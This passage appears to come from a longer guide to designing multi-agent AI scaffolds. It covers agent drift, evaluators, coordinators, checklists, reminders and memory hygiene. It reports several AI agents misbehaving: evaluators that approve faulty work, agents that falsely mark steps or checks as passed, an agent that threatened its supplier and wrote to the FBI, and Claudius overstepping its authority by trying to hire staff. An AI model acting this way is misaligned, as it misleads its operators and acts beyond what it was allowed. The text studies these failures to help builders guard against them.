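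The pattern also appears in later models. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models each hold five conversations with a copy of themselves. The conversations opened with "Hello!", ran for 60 messages and had no set task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic phase within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Anthropic made both Claude models, so the developer alone does not determine whether a model drifts.

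Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which phase a conversation had reached, and its judgments may be biased because it was also one of the models that drifted. A separate comparison of the messages' content also found a difference between the two groups of conversations, so the judging probably did not create it. The researchers did not run these conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the two strongest models in their study, so it is unknown whether those models drift in the same way.

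Surprisingly, most of the models gave more safe answers to harmful requests after the conversations, and the gain was larger when the conversation had ended in bliss. Lopez-Sola and colleagues interpret this difference cautiously because the blissful conversations came mostly from different models than the others. For a shopkeeper using such agents, the problem is that none of them is attending to the business.

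### Turn limits, outside facts and separate jobs

Several of these studies used a turn limit, which ends a drifting conversation whatever caused the drift. Luo and Laban stopped their agents after 25 turns each to prevent runaway conversations, and the Salesforce team stopped after 12. None of the studies compared different limits, so how well they work is untested.

The right turn limit depends on the conversation. In the Salesforce study, a limit of seven turns would have prevented much of the echoing, but also most of the sales, because the average conversation took about nine turns. Two agents with nothing to negotiate could manage with far fewer. Luo and Laban also had a model read the latest messages and end the conversation once someone had said goodbye or thank you. A detector like this would have suited Cash and Claudius, who kept telling each other that everything was complete.

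No one seems to have tested whether bringing outside facts into each exchange keeps agents apart. The scaffold could attach the day's sales and the bank balance to every message between Cash and Claudius, so that each has at least something besides praise to respond to. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers indirect support. It tracked models' internal activity and found that they stayed close to their usual assistant character when helping with code or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical talk about AI. Concrete work may prevent drift, or emotional and philosophical subjects may cause it. Access to facts is not enough to protect a role, since the Salesforce hotel agents could look up rooms and prices and echoing still occurred.

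Separate roles and tools have a mixed record too. Anthropic credits them with part of Clothius's success, but it never ran the shop without them for comparison. The Salesforce agents had different roles, goals and tools, and some still echoed most of the time. Dividing the tools did limit the consequences, because only the hotel agent could make a booking. A customer agent that announced "your booking is confirmed" had not booked anything. Builders should therefore divide tools at least as carefully as roles. They should most closely watch agents in roles that training has not prepared them for, such as a buyer who is supposed to haggle.

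### Different models

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so an obvious remedy is to give each agent a different one. This rule has been tested more than any of the others, with mixed results.

Ko and Geiping measured how far two different models move toward each other in a debate. They compared the distance between the models' final positions when each debates its own copy with the distance when they debate each other. Across 17 pairs, the distance was on average 23.6% smaller when the models debated each other. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68% of their gap, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart. So different models usually keep some distance, but how much depends on the pair.

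Agents also pick up each other's habits. GPT-4.1 nano moved most toward its partners, and Claude Haiku moved least. Claude Haiku also made its partners comment more on the conversation. Models that flatter a lot drew more flattery from their partners. A builder who pairs a firm manager with a flattering worker could end up with two flatterers, so it makes sense to test that pair before relying on it.

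In larger groups, mixing models has shown little benefit in keeping agents apart. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of ten agents debated, with half the agents on one small open model and half on another. They gave in to one another about as often as agents in single-model teams, and in six of eight comparisons the mixed team did worse than a team using only the better of its two models. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), mixing models for code review, hiring and peer review did not remove the shared blind spots. Maliha and colleagues found that agents in ten-agent teams with only role prompts kept to their roles in 69.7% of turns when the models differed, compared with 72.6% when they were the same.

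Mixing different models can help on problems with a definite answer. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that mixed teams beat the best single model on a test of formal logic, both when the agents voted and when they debated. A builder who wants a second opinion on a calculation may therefore benefit from using a different model. Claudius and Cash, however, mostly discussed whether a customer deserved an exception, a question with no definite answer.

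Mixed groups seem to take longer to agree, according to *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), so a turn limit could end the conversation before they do. In the same experiments, an agent at the centre of a group sided more often with agents that ran on its own model than with the rest. If a manager such as Cash oversaw two shopkeepers and shared a model with only one, that one might get its discounts approved more easily.

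## Separate evaluators and central coordinators

Seymour Cash had to decide whether a customer deserved an exception, and Claudius could always make the case for another one. An evaluator agent has the narrower job of checking finished work against a standard. It doesn't set goals, do the work or grant exceptions. If Claudius reports that it has bought 50 cans of soda and priced them at a profit, an evaluator can look up the supplier's confirmation, the payment and the price list without asking Claudius, so Claudius has no chance to argue.

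An evaluator can judge work more reliably than a manager because it can use facts that the worker's messages cannot change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about software, where a test passes or fails whatever the model says about its code. The guide recommends using such tests wherever they exist and reserving a model's judgment for matters like the clarity of documentation. In those judgments, a model tends to be lenient with its own output and may score the same text differently each time.

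An evaluator that only reads the worker's report loses this advantage. An evaluator also needs work to check, and the all-night conversations between Cash and Claudius produced none.

### A contract before the code

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) describes a scaffold he built at Anthropic in which three agents write software over several hours. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The planner leaves out detailed technical decisions because a mistake in one would carry over into everything that depends on it. A generator then writes the code one feature at a time, and an evaluator tests each feature.

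Before the generator writes any code for a feature, it proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a contract that lists what the finished feature must do. The contract for a game's level editor had 27 criteria. The agents communicate through files.

When the generator has finished, the evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through the pages as a customer would. It also sends requests to the server and checks what the database contains. It then grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The feature fails if any grade is below its minimum. The evaluator sends the generator a description of the faults to fix.

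One contract required that users be able to fill a rectangle with tiles by dragging the mouse. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended. The code had a function for filling rectangles, but releasing the mouse button did not trigger it properly. A reviewer who only read the code might have passed the feature because the function existed.

The generator and evaluator also negotiate the contract, and negotiation between agents worked badly for Cash and Claudius. But the generator and evaluator negotiate before there is any work to defend, and they can refer to the planner's specification. The generator could still propose easy tests and the evaluator could accept them. Rajasekaran does not report how often this happened. A person could guard against it by reading the contract, which takes much less time than reviewing the code.

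### A working game at twenty times the cost

Rajasekaran gave the full scaffold and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that lets people make retro video games. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent finished in 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked fine at first, but the characters in the game did not respond to any input. The full scaffold took six hours, cost $200, and produced a game he could play. That game still had flaws, including a wall too high to jump over that left him stuck.

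The scaffold's playable game was much better than the single agent's broken one, but Anthropic reports no repeated runs of either setup, and the scaffold's designer judged the results himself. For the $200 that the scaffold run cost, he could also have run the single agent about 22 times and kept the best game.

The comparison also can't show how much the evaluator contributed, because the planner had expanded the request into 16 features and the agents had 18 times as long to work. Part of the gain may have come from telling the generator how its work would be graded. In an earlier experiment with web pages, Rajasekaran gave the grading criteria to both the generator and the evaluator. The generator's first drafts were noticeably better than pages made without any such prompting, even before the evaluator had commented on them. Telling a worker the criteria costs almost nothing, so builders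 should try that before they pay for an evaluator.

He later removed parts of the scaffold one at a time, using the newer Opus 4.6. The model no longer needed to work feature by feature, and the evaluator tested the whole application after each round of building. On a program for composing music, three rounds of testing cost $10.39 of the $124.70 total, or about 8%. Most of the money went on building and repairs. The evaluator still found serious gaps, such as a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. It could not hear, so it was less useful for judging the music.

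Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost on tasks the model cannot yet do reliably alone. On easier tasks, the evaluator had become unnecessary. A builder therefore has to compare performance with and without the evaluator again whenever the model changes.

### Finding faults and approving the work anyway

The evaluator did not work well at first. In early runs, Rajasekaran watched it find real faults, explain them away as unimportant, and approve the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs.

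Cash had similarly rejected the forged board minutes and later accepted them. But Cash had Claudius to talk to, while the evaluator persuaded itself, so keeping the worker out of the conversation is not enough to make a checker stick to its objections. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures in teams of agents, lists "detection without consequence" as a verification failure.

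Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs for places where its judgment differed from his own, then rewrote its prompt to address them. After several rounds, he found its grading reasonable, although it still missed bugs in parts of the application that it had not tested thoroughly. In his experience, making a separate evaluator sceptical is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. Correcting an evaluator this way requires a person who judges better than it does and has time to read its logs.

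A scaffold could also take the final decision away from the evaluator. The evaluator would mark each criterion in the contract as met or not met, and ordinary code would reject the feature if any were not met. The minimum grades already work partly this way, but the evaluator chooses the grades, so it can still excuse a fault by grading generously.

If the worker does the checking instead, it can miss many errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents on command-line tasks and found that they tried to check a complete solution 99.5% of the time. When a check indicated an error, it was right about 93% of the time, yet many errors went undetected. Telling these agents to "verify your work" would add little, because they already run checks that don't cover the places where the errors are.

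*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified failures in 1,642 runs and found similar problems in teams of agents. Verification problems accounted for 23.5% of the failures. An agent checked the work incorrectly in 9.1% of all failures, the check was missing or incomplete in 8.2%, and the run stopped too early in 6.2%. For example, a team that wrote a chess program confirmed that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task raised success by 15.6%. These systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

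*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to newer models. Incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50%, respectively, with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a run in which the agent declares a wrong answer correct counts as both a failure and a case of incorrect verification. The gap therefore doesn't show that bad checks caused the failures.

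Tests written as code can also be too lenient. A worker can't persuade them to pass its work, but they can still pass work that is wrong. *Veritas* (2026) audited the programs that score agents on benchmarks, using one agent to look for defects and another to try to refute each finding. Of the 158 defects that were not refuted, 91 made the scoring too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One program judged a statistical analysis by searching the script for five text patterns, and a single line of code that never runs could match all five.

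Asking a model which criteria can be checked by code is also risky. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that every model it tested leaned towards claiming that a verifier could check rules that require judgment. The finding rests on 24 such rules from one company's credit agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Instead of relying on the model's opinion, a builder can test each check on work known to be good and on work with planted faults.

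### When the checker has the worker's blind spots

Tests with planted faults can still mislead about how useful an evaluator is. The worker has usually fixed the faults it could see before the evaluator receives the work, so the evaluator's usefulness depends on how many of the remaining faults it can find.

Suppose a worker introduces 100 faults, catches 80 in its own check and passes the other 20 to an evaluator that also catches 80% of faults overall. If the evaluator's misses are independent of the worker's, it misses 20% of those 20, and four faults get through. If it misses exactly the same faults as the worker, all 20 get through.

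Most pairs will be somewhere in between. When both agents miss a share q of faults and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is q² + r × q × (1 − q). With q at 0.2, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 |
| 0.39 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 17 |
| 1 (identical) | 20 |

The evaluator is 80% accurate on the full set of 100 faults in every row, so a builder who tests it on randomly chosen faults could not tell the rows apart. Testing it on faults the worker has already missed would show the difference.

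The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which measured the average correlation between the errors of nine models that judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The nine judges together provided as much information as 2.2 independent ones, by the study's estimate. These models were labelling text, so the correlation between the errors of a worker and those of an evaluator that tests software may be quite different.

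The evidence on giving the evaluator a different model is also mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, and that it overrates weaker models most when they come from its own family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. The 2026 study used data on which of two responses people prefer, whereas the 2025 study compared answers with known correct ones. A different model may therefore help more when the evaluator is judging facts than when it is judging matters of taste, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

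Builders can measure the overlap for their own pair of models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses the Jaccard overlap, the number of defects both reviewers find divided by the number at least one finds. Two reviewers that each find 80 of 100 defects have an overlap of 1 if they find the same 80. If their misses are independent, they find 64 defects in common and 96 in total, for an overlap of 0.67.

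Giving the two agents different evidence may separate them more reliably than giving them different models. The evaluator that tried the rectangle tool dragged the mouse and looked at the result, so it did not need better judgment than the generator.

### What a central coordinator adds

A central coordinator acts as both manager and evaluator. It divides a task among several workers and checks their results before combining them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares this design with four others: a single agent, "independent" teams whose members work separately while a program simply joins their answers, teams whose members debate one another, and teams with both a coordinator and direct contact between workers. The study covers nine models, six benchmarks and 260 configurations, with the same tools and roughly the same computing budget for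 each design.

The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often. The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret because the study also reports that independent teams had no coordination failures.

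The failure rates differ much less. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times as often as single agents. Teams with a coordinator failed on 53.7%, about as often as single agents. Error amplification also did not significantly predict success after the researchers controlled for other measures. The coordinator seems to have made up for the harm of splitting the work, but a builder could also avoid that harm by not splitting it.

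*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose four workers each do one part of a task, each makes an error 5% of the time, and any error spoils the result. Without a check, the team fails 18.5% of the time. If a coordinator catches three in four errors, the team fails 4.9% of the time, about as often as a single worker errs. The model assumes that the workers' errors are independent and that the coordinator catches errors at a constant rate, but neither assumption would hold if the agents shared blind spots.

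Results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for single agents. One worker could read company filings while another followed the news. But independent teams, which did no cross-checking, also improved on the single agent by 57% in relative terms, so most of the gain came from dividing the work. On a planning task set in Minecraft, teams with a coordinator succeeded only 28.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for single agents. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns, while the team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check an inventory that every agent could already see.

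Kim and colleagues' coordinator planned and assigned the work as well as evaluating it, so they did not test an evaluator by itself. Their most robust finding is that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. On a web-browsing benchmark, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, so a limited budget is probably better spent on the workers.

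Later studies support this caution. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the earlier experiments involved no users, and concludes that the burden of proof is on those who propose multi-agent designs for agents that serve users. In the simulations of *OrchBench* (2026), teams beat a single agent by 0.302 on a quality score when each agent had a 16,000-token context window, because the single agent had to keep compressing its history. With 128,000-token windows, the advantage shrank to 0.007, so a longer context window can remove one of the main reasons for using a team.

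Teams can also fail because of how their members communicate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies such failures in multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer. It recommends verifying answers, checking the evidence and preserving disagreement, with human review where the risks are high. The study focused on failed runs, so it cannot show how often teams make the same mistakes and still succeed.

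None of these experiments ran long enough to show much about spirals. Kim and colleagues' agents used about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial, a tiny fraction of a full run of Vending-Bench. A later experiment, in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), included an agent that failed at every step. The agents in that system have no coordinator. They post their findings to a shared store, where the messages that other agents cite most become easier to notice. The failing agent posted nothing, and the healthy agents carried on without it.

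A spiralling agent would be a harder test because it keeps posting. Cash and Claudius kept repeating each other, so a system that ranks messages by citations might well have put "eternal transcendence" near the top.

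## Procedures, checklists and task lists

According to Anthropic, a rule about checking quotes helped Claudius's shop more than the manager did. In phase one, when someone asked for a new product, Claudius immediately quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In phase two, it had to check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic ranks this among its most effective changes and writes that it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters".

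### A lookup before a promise

Suppose an employee asks for a desk lamp and adds that $20 would be great. If Claudius answers at once, the only price in its context is the employee's $20. A required lookup adds the supplier's price, say $31, and a delivery time of nine days before Claudius writes its quote. If Claudius promised $20 before the lookup, that promise would also be in its context, and Claudius would have to honour it at a loss or break it. A model trained to be helpful will often honour it.

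A procedure like this runs whenever a particular event occurs, such as a product request, so it works even if the agent doesn't suspect that anything is wrong. The Vending-Bench agent that wrote to the FBI was certain of its facts, so an instruction to check when in doubt would not have helped, but one to check before every complaint might have helped.

Anthropic says it forced Claudius to follow the procedure, but the procedure it describes was an instruction in the prompt that Claudius could have ignored. Anthropic also says the new research tools helped a lot, and Claudius could hardly have made the checks without them. The shop's results therefore can't show how much the procedure itself contributed.

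### A list on which everything starts as failing

Software projects need a longer procedure, because the work outlasts any one context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes how its coding agents failed when given only a short request, such as to build a copy of claude.ai. An agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the basic application working again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that a lot was already built and declare the job done.

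Anthropic's remedy begins with a first agent that writes no features. It expands the request into a list of everything the finished application must do, which came to over 200 items for the website. One entry, slightly reworded and shortened, looks like this:

```
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "'New Chat' starts an empty conversation",
  "steps": [
    "Open the main page",
    "Click 'New Chat'",
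    "Look for the welcome screen",
    "Look for the conversation in the sidebar"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every item starts with "passes" set to false. In each later session, the agent picks one failing item, builds it, tests it by following the steps, and changes "passes" to true if the test succeeds. The agent may not delete or rewrite the tests. It records its progress in a file for the next session.

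Working on one item at a time addresses the first failure, since a session that runs out of context leaves at most one feature half-built. The flags address the second. If 60 items pass, an agent can declare the work finished only by overlooking 140 entries still marked "false". Cash and Claudius had no such list when they congratulated each other on their ultimate achievement. A list of unfilled orders in their private channel would at least have shown that they still had work to do.

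The design's weak point is that the same agent builds a feature and changes the flag that marks it complete. A third-party summary of Anthropic's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, published under the same title, reports that agents often marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish. A separate evaluator could control the flags instead, at extra cost.

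### Releasing one step at a time

Anthropic developed the list through internal experiments and did not publish a controlled comparison. The closest test of the one-item rule used office procedures. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four open models tasks such as classifying dangerous goods and vetting business customers. The model either received the whole procedure in its prompt or got one step at a time from a server, which waited for the model to report a result before releasing the next step. The comparison covers 15,475 runs.

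When models could see the whole procedure, they often skipped much of it and still gave the right answer. In vetting business customers, they called fewer than half of the required tools in 31% to 49% of the runs that ended in a correct answer. Showing them one step at a time cut this to 0% to 8%. Across 12 kinds of task, it also raised the share of runs that called at least half of the required tools from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%.

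Calling half of the expected tools is a low bar. When Schabert and Peters counted only runs that called every expected tool, the step-by-step method did slightly worse for two of the four models. They also point out that the benchmark has no definitive list of the tools each task requires, so the stricter count depends on which tools are listed. Their results are good evidence that the method makes agents skip the entire procedure less often, but only weak evidence that agents complete every step. The server also moves to the next step when the model reports a result, so a model could still invent one.

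The method cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. The three larger models gave slightly fewer correct answers, by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, partly because they no longer took shortcuts. The smallest model's rate of correct answers that followed the procedure rose by 6.5 points, but about two-thirds of this gain came from tasks it had already answered correctly by a shortcut. The change in this rate also depended on the procedure. It rose by an average of 39.8 points in detecting falsified web traffic, where models had followed the prompt badly, and fell by 21.6 points in classifying videos, where the procedure branches and a model benefits from looking ahead.

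How a builder words the procedure may matter as much as how the scaffold delivers it. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the larger models, succeeded on 61% of tasks with the original procedures and 83% with rewritten ones that named the exact tool for each step, gave numerical thresholds and covered unusual cases. Adding words such as "MUST" without these details made almost no difference in early trials. For Claudius, "call the price tool, and decline if the margin is below 20%" should therefore work better than "you MUST charge a sensible price". However, the more explicit text also increased shortcuts from 0.3% to 5.1% of correct answers, apparently because the model could now infer the answer from the procedure alone.

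### Reminders that arrive when the agent needs them

An agent may follow a procedure at first and later stop. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), which describes an open-source coding agent called OpenDev, gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to run the tests after every edit. It complies for the first few turns, but after 20 tool calls it quietly stops. Bui consistently saw such lapses in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. He attributes them to the model's attention shifting towards recent messages, but reports no measurements of attention.

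OpenDev sends the agent a short reminder just before the decision it concerns, because repeating all the instructions every few turns would waste tokens on rules the agent doesn't currently need. After each round of tool calls, OpenDev checks for eight conditions, including a failed tool call that the agent has not retried, five or more file reads in a row, and an attempt to finish while to-do items are still open. If a condition holds, OpenDev adds the matching reminder as the latest message in the conversation.

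When a tool call fails, the program chooses a reminder for one of six types of error: missing permission, missing file, mismatched edit, syntax error, rate limit or timeout. If an edit fails because the file has changed, the program tells the agent to reopen the file and retry with the current content. An earlier version just told it to try again. Bui says that specific messages substantially improved recovery, and that agents obeyed reminders more often when the reminders appeared as user messages rather than system instructions. He gives no figures for either claim. The second fits the Salesforce team's experience, in which agents copied a role reminder that the program had attached to their own messages.

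Reminders can also cause a breakdown. In early versions of OpenDev, some reminders appeared on every turn, and the agent began to loop on them. Bui therefore limited how many times each type can be sent. The program sends at most three reminders about a series of errors, two about unfinished to-do items, and one each of several other types. If the agent still doesn't respond, the program goes ahead with the agent's decision, so a run can end with work undone.

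The automatic reminder in Vending-Bench was the same whatever had gone wrong, and the program could repeat it without limit. In a better design, the program would have reminded the agent to compare the inventory with the delivery date, and after the third attempt it would have stopped the reminders and called a person.

### Showing a checklist or enforcing it

Reminders still depend on the agent's cooperation. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much this matters. Their agents ran procurement projects in which a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some, and mentioned finished ones again without wanting them redone. The researchers kept the model and the projects the same and changed only how the agent learned which steps were done, blocked or cancelled. For Qwen3-235B without extra reasoning on each turn,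 the share of projects completed without an error was:

| What the agent received | Success |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist on every turn | 55% |
| An instruction about the current step | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus a program that refused forbidden actions | 98% |

In one project, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again. The agent with the checklist replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed" and ordered the certificate a second time. Putting a fact into the context is therefore not always enough, since this agent had read that the step was done and still repeated it. The agent given an instruction saying the step was done, instead of the checklist, confirmed the earlier order and did not place another.

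The 98% score mostly measures the program, which blocked forbidden actions. With the same program, an agent that blindly attempted every request would have scored about 99%. But the program can't make an agent act, so it would not have helped one that had stopped working. With reasoning on each turn, the differences between methods shrank, and the last two no longer differed significantly.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement helps when rule violations are frequent and a program can identify them from the recorded state. For example, a program can check whether an order has already gone out, but not whether a customer deserves an exception. On an airline customer service benchmark, enforcement raised the larger model's success rate from 39% to 54% but did not help a smaller model that rarely broke the rules. On another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from free text when a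 task was due. Showing the agent the record worked at least as well there as either stronger method, and the smaller model did worse with enforcement than with the conversation alone.

These experiments come closer than the shop to isolating the effect of a checklist, but they measure skipped and repeated steps within a single task. Neither they nor Schabert and Peters' runs tested an agent over weeks of work, during which it might form a false belief and act on it.

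### A missing delivery as a checklist

A checklist might have stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from threatening its Vending-Bench supplier over goods that had not yet arrived. A builder could have given it the following procedure, to start whenever the stocking tool reports that an ordered item is missing:

1. Open the supplier's confirmation and copy the expected delivery date into the order record. If the date is today or later, set a reminder for the next morning and go on with other work.
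2. If the date has passed, check the inventory again and read every email from the supplier since the order. If the goods have arrived, stock them and close the case.
3. If they haven't arrived, send the supplier one message with the order number and ask where the delivery is. Don't mention fraud or legal action. Set a reminder for two days later.
4. If the goods are still missing by then, send a person the order number, the amount and the records from the earlier steps. Don't write to the supplier or any authority in the meantime. Treat the money as spent and keep the shop running.

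The first step alone would probably have prevented this breakdown by making the agent wait. The second step is verification. Gemini 2.0 Flash did roughly this when it recovered in Vending-Bench, but only by chance and after more than a thousand messages.

A procedure should have the agent check whether a case is resolved before it considers escalation. In a pilot by Schabert and Peters, a customer service procedure listed the conditions for escalating a case before those for treating it as resolved. Models found that a case met the escalation conditions and never reached the conditions for resolution. They scored 14 points lower when they received this procedure one step at a time than when it was in the prompt. Putting the conditions for a resolved case first reduced the gap to 4 points.

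The last sentence of step 4 gives the agent something else to do while it waits, because people don't always answer. Andon Labs' agents broke down while waiting for staff to handle refunds.

Code could enforce parts of this checklist. The email tool could block messages to a supplier about a missing order until the record contains a delivery date, allow one message per order every two days, and reject any address that isn't on a list of suppliers and staff. These rules would have blocked the shrinking deadlines and the report to the FBI. A filter for threats would sometimes be wrong, because whether a message sounds threatening is a matter of judgment. No one has tested this checklist, and an agent might still fill its notes with accusations it couldn't send.

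### Errors that no one foresaw

An Anthropic employee told Claudius that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It backed down when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

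The delivery checklist would not have applied, because no delivery was missing. A broader rule could cover both cases by requiring the agent to find the record that would show a loss before acting on a report of one. Claudius could have compared the stock with the sales, or asked someone to count what was in the fridge. But a broader rule leaves more to the agent, which has to recognise that the rule applies and choose the right record.

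Even with the right checklist, an agent can report completing a step that it skipped. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to take a snapshot of a booking page after each click. The agent skipped the snapshot, wrote that it could see the reservation details, and created two real calendar events for the flights. In *AgentLens* (2026), at least 15 of 32 reviews of how coding agents followed instructions reported skipped or merged steps or missed stopping points. One agent jumped from step 2 to step 8. At least 10 reviews reported verification failures, including claims that every check had passed when some had failed.

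A scaffold can make such false ticks harder by marking the steps itself. It would count step 1 of the delivery checklist as done only if the log shows that the agent opened the confirmation, though the log can't show whether the agent used what it read. Zhang and colleagues' program also marked steps itself, accepting only a valid order as proof that a step was complete.

Agents that follow a strict procedure also repeat any mistakes in it. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse task because a faulty barcode tool made the answer reached by following the procedure wrong in 41% of cases, and models that bypassed the tool scored higher. Someone has to review the procedure when its results look odd, and again when the model changes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that a scaffold's assumptions about what the model cannot do alone go out of date. This happened with Rajasekaran's one-feature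 rule, which he dropped when he moved to Opus 4.6.

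## Memory hygiene: what an agent writes down for itself

Memory hygiene means rules on what an agent may write to lasting notes, and on how the scaffold or a person checks, corrects and deletes those notes. If an agent fills its notes with accusations that the scaffold blocked it from sending, the accusations reappear in every later session that loads the notes, even after a restart.

### How a false belief survives a fresh start

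Agents keep lasting memory in roughly three forms. Free notes are text the agent writes for itself, usually in files. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes the usual tools, which let an agent create, read, update and delete such files across conversations. Structured records have fixed fields, like those in Claudius's customer relationship software. Past episodes are logs of earlier tasks. The scaffold finds the logs of the tasks most similar to the current one and adds them to the prompt.

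Free-form notes are the easiest way for a false belief to carry over into a later session. The Vending-Bench agent that wrote to the FBI wrongly believed its business was dead. If it had written that in its notes, a new session would have loaded the claim without any record of the failed stocking attempt or the supplier's email, and the agent would have had even less reason to doubt it.

An agitated tone may return the same way. This is a guess, because neither Andon Labs nor Anthropic reports whether an agent later reread the notes about a payment apocalypse or the 27 notes that Claudius claimed after its all-night conversation with Cash. But agents closely imitate stored work that resembles their current task, so the guess is plausible.

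### Agents copy what they have stored

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely agents imitate examples stored in their memory. They ran three agents through long series of tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The scaffold stored finished tasks as examples for later ones. The more a stored task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output.

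That helps when the stored answer is right. When it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error and the scaffold stores the repeat, so the agent has two bad examples to copy in later tasks. The researchers compared the driving agent with a version that got the same examples with the answers corrected. The second version did better immediately, and when the scaffold stored everything, the gap widened as the run went on.

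The share of tasks each agent got right depended heavily on what the scaffold let into memory:

| What the scaffold added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

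Storing everything was worse than adding nothing, although the difference for network attacks was about three tasks in 1,200. The last row shows what a near-perfect check could achieve, but a shopkeeper has no list of correct answers to check against. The third row is more realistic, with mixed results. Storing only what a model approved nearly doubled accuracy on health records but left the driving agent worse off than with no new memories. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so current agents may copy their memories less faithfully.

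### Notes that get worse with each rewrite

Many scaffolds store general lessons instead of whole episodes. After each task, a model rewrites the notes to include what the agent has just learned. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a failure of this method on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and web apps. The model rewrote all of the agent's notes at every step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

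The researchers call this context collapse. They describe a single case, so it is unclear how often it happens. A few lines of code could have prevented this one by rejecting any new version less than half as long as the old one. In *TRUSTMEM* (2026), a model checks each edit more thoroughly, testing whether it keeps the important new information, leaves valid older notes intact and adds only what the evidence supports.

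Zhang, Hu and colleagues' remedy is to keep the notes as a list of separate items. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. A model proposes new items, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so no model regenerates the whole file.

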